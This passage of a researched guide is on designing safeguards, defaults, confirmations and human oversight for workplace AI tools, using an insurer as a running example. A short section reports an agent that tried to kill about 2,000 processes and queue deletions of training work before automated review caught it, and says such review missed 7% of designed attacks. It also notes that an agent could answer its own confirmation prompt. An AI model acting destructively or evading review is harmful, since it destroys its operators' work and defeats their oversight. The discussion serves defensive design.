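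A tool can also avoid repeating a false alarm by saving the user's answer, as Firefox did. If an employee confirms that Ms Novak's lawyer may receive her reports, the insurer's tool needn't show the warning again when her reports go to that lawyer. It should still show the warning if someone tries to send the lawyer another customer's file.

### Which confirmation to use for a risky action

Once the trigger is good enough, the designer has to choose what happens when it fires. If an employee asks an AI tool to delete a folder of old complaints, for example, the five common safeguards would catch different mistakes.

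| Safeguard | What it catches | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | A slip of the mouse | A wrong decision, or a click made out of habit | A second or two each time |
| Typing the folder's name | Choosing the wrong folder from a list | Deleting the intended folder for a bad reason | Several seconds each time |
| A waiting period before deletion | A hasty decision, if someone reconsiders it | A mistake nobody thinks about again | A delay to every legitimate deletion |
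| An undo window after deletion | A mistake someone notices in time | A mistake they notice too late, or data that has already left the company | Storage, but almost no effort for the user |
| A second person's approval | A mistake that a fresh reader can see, or dishonesty by one employee | A mistake both people make, or approval without reading | Two people's time, and a wait |

The plain question is the weakest of the five, because a person who has just decided to delete the folder has already answered it. The nearest evidence is the 84% of Firefox users who made the third click, though dismissing a warning isn't the same as deleting a file. Small hurdles can still make some difference. Felt and colleagues cite earlier tests in which hiding the option to continue raised the share of people who heeded a warning by 2 to 15%, depending on how complex the extra steps were.

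Typing a name to confirm an action makes the employee look at what they have selected, but only if the name means something to them. "Complaints 2019, Leeds office" is a better check than "folder_10482". An AI agent can type a name as easily as it can press a button, so the tool must send the confirmation request to the employee and prevent the agent from answering it.

An undo window is usually the best choice where it is possible, because only people who deleted the folder by mistake have to do anything. A warning that is right once in 200 times also interrupts the 199 people who meant to delete the folder. The undo window should last as long as it takes to discover a typical mistake. Ten seconds is enough for a slip of the mouse, but the insurer might not notice that a complaint is missing until the customer next calls, so it could keep deleted folders for 30 days.

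A waiting period is more useful when the action can't be undone and someone has a reason to reconsider. If an insurer's employee asks to send a customer's entire file to a new address, the insurer could hold the file until the next day and notify the customer at the old address, so that the customer has a chance to report fraud.

As with automated review of an agent's actions, a second person helps most if they make different mistakes from the first. If two employees each miss 20% of bad requests, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% get past both. If the second employee trusts the first and approves everything, 20% still get through and the check has doubled the work. The insurer can help the second employee judge independently by showing them the request and the original documents but not the first employee's conclusion. A second review takes so much time that it is best kept for irreversible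 actions.

### Making people think before they accept an AI's answer

Deciding when to interrupt someone reading an AI's answer is harder. A tool can catch a bad letter by comparing two names, but it usually can't tell when its own answer is wrong, and the reader may not suspect anything either. In the experiment in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), an assistant that had been helpful silently began giving wrong answers. Accuracy fell to around 20% among people who hadn't watched the relevant part of the video, while their confidence stayed about the same as in the other conditions.

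Rewarding accuracy doesn't seem to solve this. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes experiments in which people could decline to answer a question at no cost. Those with access to AI advice rarely declined, even when the advice was wrong and a wrong answer cost them ten cents. AI advice also nearly doubled their confidence.

Designers have tried to counter this with *cognitive forcing*, which makes people think before they can continue. The best-known experiment, in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021), asked people to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in pictures of meals and replace it. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately, in some cases with a confidence figure. Others had to choose their own answer first, click a button to see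 the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

The table compares the two approaches for the first part of the task, finding the ingredient. The researchers analysed answers from 199 people and found no significant differences among the three forcing designs.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
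| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, people did better with forcing, but still much worse than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, the figures imply that forcing lowered accuracy from roughly 72% to 67% when the AI was right. People also rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). Forcing is worthwhile if following a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

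More recent experiments also find that committing to an answer first can make people reject good advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then its explanation. They knew the AI had been right about 76% of the time, yet after seeing its answer they were right only 49.8% of the time. The more confident they had been in their own answer, the less likely they were to switch. The explanation made them more confident but no more accurate (48.8%). The experiment's statistics suggest that only about 27 people took part.

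*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) reports an experiment that varied when people could use AI while writing an essay. People who worked alone first and had enough time showed less bias towards their own side than people who never had AI, and made about as many arguments. Those who worked alone first but had too little time got the AI too late for it to help much. An insurer that asks staff to form their own view of a claim before seeing the AI's answer must therefore give them enough time, or they will probably type anything to see the answer.

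A delay alone may increase trust in the AI. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people writing and advice tasks and made the AI wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds before each reply. The wait didn't change how people used the AI, but those who waited only 2 seconds rated its answers as less thoughtful and less useful. Many assumed that a slower AI was thinking harder, though everyone used the same model. Tan and colleagues didn't test whether people caught more errors. Buçinca's 30-second wait may have worked better because people had the picture in front of them and could look for the answer themselves.

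Displaying the AI's confidence is quicker, but people don't simply adjust their trust to match it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were 0.2 to 0.4 points more confident in their decisions, on a seven-point scale, when the AI's certainty was high. Explaining the uncertainty had no detectable effect on their confidence or on how much they said they relied on the AI. People may also resist a confident answer that they don't want to believe. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people judged whether statements were truthful after seeing made-up AI verdicts with varying levels of confidence, and they tended to wrongly reject verdicts that confidently called a statement a lie. A confidence figure is only useful if the AI is right about as often as the figure implies.

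Asking people specific questions about the AI's work is more promising, although the gain is uncertain. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Before judging the work, one group identified the assumptions behind the plan, a second considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

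The people who checked assumptions missed the fewest errors, and those who answered "what if" questions missed the most. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the group with no questions. Checking assumptions didn't increase reported mental effort, and doing both exercises brought no clear benefit. People still rated the "what if" questions as more helpful. Similarly, in Buçinca's experiment, people who liked and trusted the AI system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. Designers therefore can't rely on satisfaction surveys to choose between these exercises.

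Friction can also keep people involved in the work without making them more accurate. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) had 24 people try six deliberately awkward chatbots on short writing tasks. One required a prompt of at least 20 words, another made users draft their own reply first, a third showed its answer for only 15 seconds at a time, and a fourth made users hold down four keys at once to read the answer. All six took longer and felt like more work than an ordinary chatbot, but they also gave people a stronger sense that the writing was their own. Their effects on memory were mixed, and the study didn't measure whether people caught the AI's mistakes. The added effort was useful when people spent it on the writing, but having to struggle with the interface hindered them.

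*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), an overview of the field, suggests adding an extra click or a disclaimer at critical moments. The browser data give little reason to expect a click to help much. An insurer whose AI recommends whether to pay claims would do better to ask the employee a question that can be answered only from the file, such as "On what date does the policy's cover end?" It could ask this only when the AI recommends refusing a large claim, since a wrong recommendation would do the most harm there and the employee can justify spending an extra minute.

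## Skilled users and high stakes

A default protects poorly when users know enough to have their own view of the subject, or when a single unprotected use could be disastrous. Skilled users often have good reasons to override a default, so deployers have to give them a safe way to do it. When the possible harm is catastrophic, deployers can't rely on users' choices to prevent it.

### Whether experience weakens defaults

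Löfgren, Martinsson and colleagues (2011), in *Are experienced people affected by a pre-set default option*, tested a default on environmental economists, who knew the subject unusually well. When registering for a 2008 conference in Gothenburg, the economists could pay to offset the carbon emissions of their flights, at €10 from within Europe or €40 from elsewhere. One group's form had "pay" preselected, another's had "not pay" preselected, and a third group had to choose before they could finish registering.

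Of the 240 economists in the analysis, 43.2% paid when paying was the default, 39.3% when not paying was the default, and 46.8% when they had to choose. These differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.63).

Löfgren and colleagues conclude that defaults weaken with experience, but their sample was too small to show that the effect disappears. If the three groups were about equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for the 3.9-point difference runs from roughly −11 to 19 points. That range excludes the 27-point average from the studies Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled, but not a moderate effect. The experiment also had no inexperienced comparison group.

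Doctors are experts too, and defaults clearly affect what they prescribe. Chiu and colleagues (2018) studied a Connecticut hospital system that lowered the preselected number of opioid pills for patients going home after surgery from 30 to 12. Prescriptions for exactly 30 pills fell from about 40% of the total to 13%, while prescriptions for exactly 12 rose from 2% to 25%. The median fell from 30 pills to 20, and refills did not rise significantly. The study compared prescriptions before and after the change, at a time when American doctors were prescribing fewer opioids anyway. Montoy and colleagues (2020) randomly varied the default in two American emergency departments and found that each extra tablet in the default added 0.19 tablets to the average prescription, so raising the default from 5 to 15 would add about two tablets.

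People probably resist a default when they already have a settled view on the particular question, and general expertise doesn't seem to be enough. Most environmental economists have probably decided what they think of carbon offsets, but a surgeon may have no firm view on whether a patient needs 12 pills or 20. The insurer's fraud investigators will reject masking that hides the names they have to compare, but they may well keep the tool's default storage period.

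### Experienced users of a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how people supervised Claude Code as they gained experience, when the default was to approve each action by hand. New users let the agent run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions. The share passed 40% after roughly 750 sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent) among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

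Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users supervise differently, watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but interruptions would increase in any case, because users who no longer approve each action can't stop the agent by refusing and have to interrupt it instead. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). They seem to step in mostly to get better work, and the figures don't measure how many dangerous actions they catch. Users who stayed for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start.

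Independent data suggest that users mostly correct agents after they have acted. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) analysed almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to have their work with coding agents logged. The developers interrupted 4.5% of turns, but corrected, rejected or reported a failure in the agent's work in 45.7%, about ten times as many. Correcting the agent afterwards is good enough when the next message can fix a bug, but it is too late if the agent has already deleted a database.

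In 41% of these developers' sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code they kept. Such code introduced about 3.8 times as many security flaws per line as code that people wrote themselves. An automatic scanner counted the flaws, and developers chose how much to delegate, so the agent may not have caused the whole difference.

People who know their subject get more from an agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports, from about 400,000 sessions, that an expert's prompt typically set off 12 actions and a novice's 5. When a session ran into trouble, experts reached a verified success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices. The comparison is partly circular, because a model rated people's expertise partly by whether they corrected the agent. It still makes sense to interrupt experts less when they can inspect and repair the result afterwards,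 but their experience with the agent is a poor reason to drop the check on an action that nobody can repair.

### Why doctors override drug alerts

Medicine has the best records of skilled people rejecting what a system recommends. When a doctor prescribes two drugs that may interact, hospital software displays an alert, and the doctor can change the prescription or override the alert. A review, *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, reports override rates of 49% to 96%, with a median of 87%. *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* attributes high override rates to alerts with little clinical relevance, poor visual design and inconsistent drug databases. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* found that most alerts in one system had appropriate content but that many didn't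 matter for the particular patient.

A high override rate therefore doesn't prove that doctors are careless. In a 2018 American study of intensive care, Wong and colleagues judged about four fifths of the overrides appropriate. The inappropriate ones were about six times as likely as the appropriate ones to be linked to actual or potential harm from a drug.

*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* provides a way to tell the two apart without reading every case. It covers 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes make them slower to break down some common painkillers. Clinicians overrode 37% of the alerts. They overrode 60% when the patient had taken such painkillers before and, the published figures imply, only 4% when the patient hadn't. Earlier use doesn't prove that the drug is safe for that patient, but the clinicians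 were evidently responding to something in the record.

Overrides that come from haste, by contrast, should be about as frequent whatever the case contains, come within a second or two of the warning, and increase before deadlines. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that with three hours left to deliver, "I'm not going to read anything." Habit has a similar effect, and *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that it can lead clinicians to miss correct alerts. The insurer can look for these patterns in its logs before deciding whether to blame the staff, the schedule or the warning.

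### How much a hospital gained by insisting

A Shanghai eye, ear, nose and throat hospital used prescription review software with three levels of force. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed the 123,914 prescriptions that the software flagged in 2024.

| Level | What the doctor had to do | Prescriptions flagged | Share stopped |
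|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 1.0% |
| Warning | Change the prescription or write a reason | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Change the prescription | 3,427 | 96.9% |

The levels covered different kinds of error, so their differing force doesn't explain the whole gap. The software also checked prescriptions against its own rules, and Tang and colleagues didn't measure harm to patients. But a reminder that stops one prescription in a hundred is nearly useless, whatever kind of error it covers.

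Having to write a reason probably made some doctors reconsider, but 97% of the 25,844 prescriptions with a written reason still went out. If a pharmacist was online, the system sent them the prescription and the reason, then issued the prescription if they didn't answer within 30 seconds. Prescriptions were therefore approved by default when the pharmacist was busy. The system sent pharmacists only 1,384 prescriptions for review all year, and 295 of those reviews timed out.

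### Expert judgment and AI advice

Overrides are valuable when the system is unreliable. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested a widely used AI model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model raised an alert in 18% of hospital stays but missed two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, so forcing doctors to follow it would have made care worse.

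Even very experienced people catch only some of an AI's mistakes. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% correctly. When it was wrong, very experienced radiologists were right 45.5% of the time, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and inexperienced ones 19.8%. A deployer should make it easy for experts to overrule an AI, but shouldn't count on them to do so every time it is wrong.

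### Default values that nobody notices

An override leaves a record, but when people accept a wrong default value without seeing it, there may be no sign of a decision. In 2013, the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority, a state agency that collects reports of medical errors, analysed 324 reports involving default values in electronic health records. About 200 involved medicine at the wrong time, and 71 involved the wrong dose. In some cases staff had left a default unchanged. In others, the software had overwritten what they typed or filled in a field they had left blank. Nearly all the reports recorded no harm to the patient, but staff can only report the errors they notice.

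Checking software can miss such errors too if its own rules are wrong. At the Shanghai hospital, the system used to flag two to four prescriptions a month for the wrong dose of a common nasal spray. In April 2024, pharmacists revised the dosage rule for children aged 3 to 11, and in May the system flagged 3,022. Doctors probably hadn't changed how they prescribed within a month, so the old rule must have let thousands of these doses through.

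AI tools create the same risk when they fill in forms. Suppose the insurer's tool writes "Injuries: none" whenever a complaint doesn't mention any. A busy handler will leave it, and the next person will assume that somebody asked the customer. The tool should leave the field blank and require the handler to choose, at least where a wrong value could change the decision. For less important fields, it could fill in a value and mark it as unconfirmed. The insurer should also make someone responsible for each default, to check it against current practice once a year.

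### Giving experts a supported exception

An expert with a good reason to leave a default needs an approved way to do it, or they will find an unapproved one. The insurer's eight fraud investigators have to notice when one person files claims under slightly different names, which is impossible if the tool masks the names. If the insurer refuses to turn masking off for them, the investigators may paste the files into a free chatbot. If it turns masking off for everyone, the other 392 employees lose a protection they have no reason to give up.

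The insurer can instead grant a logged exception, which records:

- who may use it, here eight named investigators;
- what it changes and for which files, here masking in fraud cases only;
- the reason, specific enough for someone else to check;
- the protections that stay on, such as login, logging and a ban on sending the files outside the company;
- who approved it, and the date it ends.

The end date matters because an exception without one becomes the team's new default. If this exception lasts 60 days, masking should resume automatically on day 61. A week before the exception expires, the tool can show the investigators a prompt that lets them renew it in a minute if they still need it. Renewal should take less effort than the original request, or people will look for a permanent way around it.

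The approver has to answer quickly, but silence shouldn't count as approval. The insurer could promise an answer within one working day and name a deputy. Some work, such as meeting a court deadline, can't wait that long. Many hospitals have "break-glass" access, which lets staff open a restricted patient record immediately in an emergency, and the hospital reviews the reason afterwards. The insurer could do the same, provided someone carries out the review.

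Requiring a reason rarely stopped a prescription in Shanghai, so the reasons are mainly useful as information. If ten of the twelve exceptions in a quarter are for the same need, the default is wrong for that team and the insurer should change it. If the reason is usually "needed for work" and most requests come on the last day of the month, the team probably needs more time. Practitioners may also welcome the record. Of those Salerno and colleagues surveyed, 58% wanted lasting logs of what an agent had done, and 56% wanted finer control over what it could reach.

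### What the last 5% can cost

A default that 95% of people keep is very sticky, but it leaves 5% exposed. Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm. For a harm that needs to happen only once, the useful figure is:

*Chance of at least one disaster = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ*

Here *n* is the number of unprotected uses and *q* is the chance that each one causes the disaster. Suppose staff use the insurer's tool 120,000 times a year, and that one unprotected use in 100 produces a badly worded draft, which the handler can correct, and one in 100,000 leaks the whole customer database.

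| Share of uses protected | Unprotected uses per year | Bad drafts per year | Chance of a database leak in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6,000 | 60 | 5.8% |
| 99% | 1,200 | 12 | 1.2% |
| 99.9% | 120 | About 1 | 0.12% |

Sixty bad drafts a year are a nuisance, but a 5.8% yearly chance of leaking every customer's data means a leak about once in 17 years, which is too often if the company might not survive it. To cut that chance to about one in a thousand, the insurer would have to protect 99.9% of uses. Few defaults get near that. Even Instagram's protections for younger teenagers, who need a parent's permission to loosen them, reached only 97%.

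The table also assumes that people who leave the default use the tool as often as everyone else. If the 5% who leave it account for 20% of uses, as heavy users might, there are 24,000 unprotected uses and the chance of a leak rises to 21%.

Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of 998,481 agent actions sampled from its public API were irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions. Some form of human involvement was visible for 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, compared with 67% on the most complex. These estimates are rough because a model made them from individual actions.

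### Stronger controls than a default

In occupational safety, the standard approach to hazards that people can't reliably avoid is the *hierarchy of controls*, which the American research institute NIOSH promotes. It ranks protections by how little they depend on people behaving correctly, with the most dependable first.

| Control | In a factory | For the insurer's AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Stop doing the dangerous job | Give the agent no access to the customer database |
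| Substitution | Use a less toxic solvent | Give the agent a copy with invented customers |
| Engineering controls | Fit a guard that stops the blade when it opens | Block exports until software has removed the names |
| Administrative controls | Train workers and post rules | Train staff, write a policy, require a second approval |
| Protective equipment | Wear gloves and goggles | Have each employee check the output before using it |

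The last row is a loose comparison. A default falls between engineering and administrative controls because it works even when nobody is paying attention, but anyone can switch it off. Companies often start at the bottom of the table because writing a policy is cheaper than separating a database. For a catastrophic harm, the insurer should start at the top and ask whether the agent needs the dangerous access at all.

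If it does, the insurer can replace the default with something stronger. A required choice suits questions where the right answer varies and the person knows which answer is right, such as whether a letter is going to the customer or the customer's lawyer. It guarantees an answer, but people can still choose wrongly, so it shouldn't be the only safeguard against disaster.

An interlock suits conditions that software can check reliably. Examples include the export block in the table and a block that stops an agent from changing a live database until a recent backup exists. Software can't judge whether a customer's whole file should go to the police. For decisions like that, a second person with the authority to refuse is better.

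These controls can be combined. An unusual export might require both removing names and getting a second approval. The insurer should reserve such combinations for the few actions that could cause large-scale, irreversible harm, because staff will find ways around an interlock that keeps stopping ordinary work.

### How people defeat interlocks

The best-known failure of this kind is the seat belt interlock in new American cars of the 1974 model year, which kept the car from starting until the people in the front seats had fastened their belts. A bag of shopping on the passenger seat could register as an unbelted person and keep the car from starting.

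Robertson (1975) observed drivers on the road and found that about 59% wore belts in cars with the interlock, compared with 28% in 1973 models that had only a light and a buzzer. The interlock roughly doubled belt use, but about four in ten drivers got around it. They could, for instance, disconnect it or fasten the belt and sit on it.

The interlock still failed politically. In October 1974, Congress barred the government from requiring it or any buzzer that lasted longer than eight seconds. Drivers' anger at the interlock thus blocked a milder requirement too, and Congress didn't ease these limits until 2012.

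Factory workers defeat interlocks for more practical reasons. They typically open or disable a guard because they can't set up the machine, clear a jam or see the workpiece with the guard closed. In a survey that the German accident insurers published in 2006, safety specialists estimated that workers had bypassed about 37% of the protective devices on metalworking machines, permanently or from time to time, and attributed about a quarter of the accidents at these machines to bypassing. These estimates may be inaccurate.

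Machine designers now try to predict this. ISO 14119, an international standard for interlocks on guards, includes a method for assessing how tempting it is to defeat an interlock. The designer lists every task people do at the machine, from normal production to cleaning and fault-finding, and asks whether they can do each one with the guard working and how much easier it would be without it. If a task is impossible with the guard closed, the designer has to provide a safe way of doing it, such as a setting in which the machine moves slowly and only while the worker holds a button down.

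The insurer can do the same for its export block. One task will be dealing with a file after the name-removal software has crashed, and the tool could let staff read the original on screen but not export it. Another will be meeting a court's demand for an unaltered document, and the tool could send the file through a separate channel that only the legal team can use. If the tool offers neither option, somebody will photograph the screen with a phone.

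The comparison with cars is limited because drivers owned the cars they were rewiring and mostly risked their own lives, while an employer can discipline staff who defeat a control that protects customers. But discipline only works if the employer finds out, and staff who share a workaround have good reason to hide it.

### Human oversight by law and for live systems

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, including those that set the price of an individual's life or health insurance. The insurer's complaint summariser probably falls outside this category. The European Commission's *Article 14*, in its current text, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The provider must enable those people to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop the system safely and remain aware of *automation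 bias*, the tendency to rely too much on automated output.

Lawmakers postponed these duties in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, such as insurance pricing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

The awareness rule looks weak given the evidence on warnings and habituation. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that it binds only the provider, although the deployer controls many causes of automation bias, such as workload and training. A provider could treat the rule as a duty to display a notice. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the rule should be read as requiring measures that actually reduce the bias, and that technical standards should refer to current research. They also warn that such measures could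 lead people to reject correct output.

Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. A deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. National or EU law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong identification could do great harm.

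Anthropic still advises people to check for themselves any high-stakes change to production infrastructure, meaning the systems that customers are using, even though few of its 1,053 testers refused a dangerous command. The testers met that command among routine prompts, which is a different task from a planned review of one important change.

The caution is due to how much damage an agent could do. In one case inside Anthropic, an agent tried to stop processes across roughly 2,000 units of running software and queued deletions that would have destroyed training work on hundreds of processors. Automated review flagged the commands before they ran. Even after Anthropic strengthened this kind of review, it missed 7% of the attacks in an outside test. Those attacks were designed to fool it, so it should miss less in ordinary work, but a company can't accept even a rare miss that would destroy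 its only copy of something.

Anthropic's product therefore also has "hard denies", actions that automated review should never approve, such as sending secrets outside the company. Administrators can add their own. A user can still take such an action by leaving automated review or running the command by hand, so the insurer would also need to withhold access from anyone who shouldn't have it.

The insurer could have the agent prepare each change to its live claims system but give it no password for that system. An engineer would run the change on a copy first, check the list of records it altered, and test that a backup can be restored. A second engineer would check the same list without seeing the first one's verdict. The system would issue a password only after both reviews, and it would be valid for one hour and only for that change.

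## Checking whether the design reduced harm

The insurer can easily count how many employees have kept the new settings. That number is useful, but the settings were meant to reduce leaks and wrong decisions, and a default can greatly change the records while hardly affecting what happens to people.

### More organ donors on paper

In 2003, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein compared consent to organ donation in 11 European countries. Where people had to opt out, an average of 98% counted as consenting, compared with about 15% where they had to opt in. Several governments have since switched to opt-out, hoping to get more organs. But donation also requires that the person die in circumstances that allow it, in a hospital with trained staff, and in many countries the family can refuse.

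Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates*, tracked the number of deceased donors in Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales before and after each country switched to an opt-out default. The odds of donation were already rising by about 2.7% a year. The switch itself had an estimated effect of -1.7% on those odds (95% interval -6.6% to +3.5%), and donations didn't grow faster afterwards. Only five of 39 opt-out countries had usable data, so the average effect might differ elsewhere.

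*Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults* (Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues, 2025) compared six countries that switched to opt-out organ donation between 2000 and 2023 with 18 that kept opt-in. It also counted living donors, who usually give a kidney.

| Donors | Change after the switch, per million people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Deceased | +1.21 | −0.70 to 3.12 |
| Living | −4.59 | −8.63 to −0.55 |
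| Total | −3.38 | −8.37 to 1.62 |

The rise of about 7% in deceased donors could be due to chance, but the 29% fall in living donors probably isn't. The total number of donors is only a rough guide to the effect on patients, because a deceased donor can give two kidneys but a kidney from a living donor tends to work better. In surveys and experiments by the same team, people under an opt-out system believed more strongly that there were already enough organs, which made them less willing to donate a kidney to a friend or stranger. Similarly, employees at the insurer who know that the tool masks names might stop looking for other personal details themselves.

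An earlier review, *Does changing defaults save lives* (Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum, 2019), is more favourable to opt-out. It lists 21 findings of higher consent, donation or transplant rates under opt-out, one of lower rates, and four that showed no difference or were inconclusive. However, it counts a rise in consent the same as a rise in donation. In one of the listed experiments, with 4,005 British adults, a pre-ticked box raised visits to the registration site by 53%, but fewer than 1% of participants completed a registration. About half of the 21 positive findings come from comparing countries, which differ in much more than their consent laws. Spain, for example, adopted opt-out in 1979, but its donation rate began to rise only ten years later, after it had built a network of transplant coordinators.

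The choice of outcome may explain part of the disagreement. *Does opt-out legislation crowd out living organ donations* (Felder and Abbasi, 2025) covers 26 countries. Those with opt-out laws had more transplants from deceased donors than the others (56.3 per million people, compared with 49.4) but fewer from living donors (6.1 compared with 12.9), so the totals were almost identical (62.41 and 62.36). Counting only deceased donors would make the opt-out countries appear to be doing better.

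England and the Netherlands switched to opt-out consent for organ donation in 2020. *Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation* (Jansen, Wind and colleagues, 2026) reports that opt-in registrations in England rose from 35% to 40% of the population, while the share of families who consented when asked fell from 69% to 57%. England had 1,432 deceased donors in 2019 and 1,207 in 2025. An evaluation commissioned by the government concluded that the law was unlikely to have caused the fall in consent, but the law evidently didn't produce the predicted rise either. Planners had expected a consent rate of 78%, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Evaluation of opt out legislation in England* (2023).

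In the Netherlands, consent among all potential donors stayed at about 35% between 2019 and 2025, even though the family consent rate rose from 42% to 56%. The family rate rose as more people registered a "no" and hospitals stopped approaching many of their families. Similarly, the share of the approved tool's users who keep masking on could rise because people who disliked masking had left for the free chatbot. The insurer would be wrong to count that rise as a success.

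A default can also fail because nobody has time to carry it out. In a trial at 11 American hospitals, the computer automatically ordered a palliative care consultation for seriously ill older patients. Doctors cancelled fewer than 10% of the orders, according to the National Institute on Aging, but only 44% of the patients got a consultation. That was well above the 17% under usual care, though the default orders didn't shorten hospital stays overall. Penn Medicine's *Scalable strategy increases inpatient palliative care* suggests that a staff shortage may explain the missing consultations. If the insurer sends every risky letter to a reviewer by default, it should count completed reviews.

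### Where the extra pension savings went

Automatic enrolment greatly increases the number of people who join a workplace pension. *Smaller than We Thought* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) examines how much of the extra money stays in retirement savings. It covers nine American companies that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both, and compares 62,430 people hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before.

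The policies appeared to raise saving by an average of 2.6% of income when the effect was projected from people's first year, using an assumption from earlier research about how many would accept the increases. With five years of data and all the losses counted, the figure was 0.6%. It was also 0.6% at the four companies that introduced automatic enrolment alone. Savings were lost in four ways, and each has a counterpart in an AI deployment.

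Employees hired before the default was introduced gradually raised their own contributions, so the gap between them and later hires narrowed. At the insurer, some staff would likewise eventually turn masking on without a default, perhaps after a colleague's mistake. The default's effect is therefore limited to the uses that would otherwise have gone unmasked.

*Fewer people accepted each later step.* In 21 pension plans that raised contributions by 1% of income a year unless the employee objected, 43% accepted the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. An insurer that tightens an agent's file access every quarter can expect more objections each time.

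*People left before they could keep the benefit.* Many employers add money that an employee keeps only after several years of service, and at these nine companies between 43% and 90% of new employees left within five years. Some AI protections also build up slowly. Over several months, a tool might build up a list of the lawyers and garages allowed to receive a customer's file, then lose it when the handler changes teams.

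Employees withdrew 42% of their balances when they left their jobs. Similarly, a handler using an AI tool can undo its protection by exporting a masked summary to a spreadsheet, typing the names back in and emailing it, and the tool's log will still record a protected use.

At one company, automatic enrolment seems to have lowered the contributions of some people who would have chosen to save more. A careful employee who used to delete files after a week might likewise accept a 30-day default.

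Nine companies are a small sample, and the long-run estimate assumes that people behave the same way in every later job. Choi and colleagues still think that automatic policies are probably good value. The insurer may also decide that a modest improvement is worthwhile, as long as it doesn't use the first year's figure to justify removing other protections.

### Better records without clearly healthier patients

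Studies of AI in clinics show a similar gap. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 patient visits at clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had a tool that checks their notes for mistakes and others didn't. Physicians who read the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Every clinician with the tool who answered a survey said it improved their care. Yet 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, took part in the study.

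In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then randomly assigned 103 clinicians in the same network to work with or without the tool. The records were again better with the tool, but treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. A modest benefit is therefore quite possible, but failures were too rare for a trial of 9,347 patients to confirm it or rule it out.

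In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (2026), Abaluck, Pless and colleagues studied health workers in Nigeria who used an AI, and had physicians examine the same patients. The health workers liked the AI's advice and changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients. Academic physicians who read the notes preferred the AI-assisted plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. Laboratory tests gave mixed results.

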